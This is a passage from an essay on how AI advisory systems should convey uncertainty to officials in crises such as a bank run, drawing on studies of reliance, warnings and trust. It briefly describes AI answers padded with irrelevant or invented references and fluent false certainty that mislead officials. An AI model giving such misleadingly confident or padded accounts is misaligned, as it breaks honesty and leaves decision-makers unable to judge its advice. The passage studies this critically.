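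Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies in which stating uncertainty reduced reliance on AI, and others in which explanations increased it.

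References are a particular risk when precedents are few. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people tend to trust answers with references even when the sources are irrelevant or invented, though trust usually falls if they check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also notes that citations can increase trust when the support is weak. A system that cited twelve documents about one bank run could easily look better informed than one that said "one case". It should state the number of cases before it lists the documents.

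Training may help people use such advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy to identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public in nine countries. The researchers can't prove that military training was the reason, and a twelve-minute survey is very different from war. They also cite evidence that people over-rely more often on a consistently accurate system than on one whose accuracy varies. Officials who have seen a system do well on thousands of routine loans may therefore be least careful with it in a bank run.

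### Constant warnings and fluent certainty

People may ignore warnings or use them as an excuse to do nothing. Chatbots already carry notices that they can make mistakes, but Villavicencio and colleagues observe that people still accept wrong answers without checking them. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An official who fears blame may therefore welcome the words "only two precedents" as a reason to wait. Vague statements of uncertainty can also be an excuse for action, as the answer "unknown" was in 1976.

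Fluent, certain-sounding advice is probably more dangerous than advice that officials ignore. An official who ignores a warning is no worse off than if it had never arrived, but one who reads "95%" has little reason to look for the missing cases or ask supervisors about the bonds. Too much distrust can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

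The best way to keep people from ignoring a warning is to say what it means for the decision. If the guarantee costs £2 billion, the system should recommend it plainly and add that the shortage of precedents doesn't matter, because every reasonable estimate is well above 5%. If it costs £20 billion, the system should say that the decision depends on an assumption that can't be settled from the record, give the estimates on either side of 50%, and name the report that could settle it by Sunday night.
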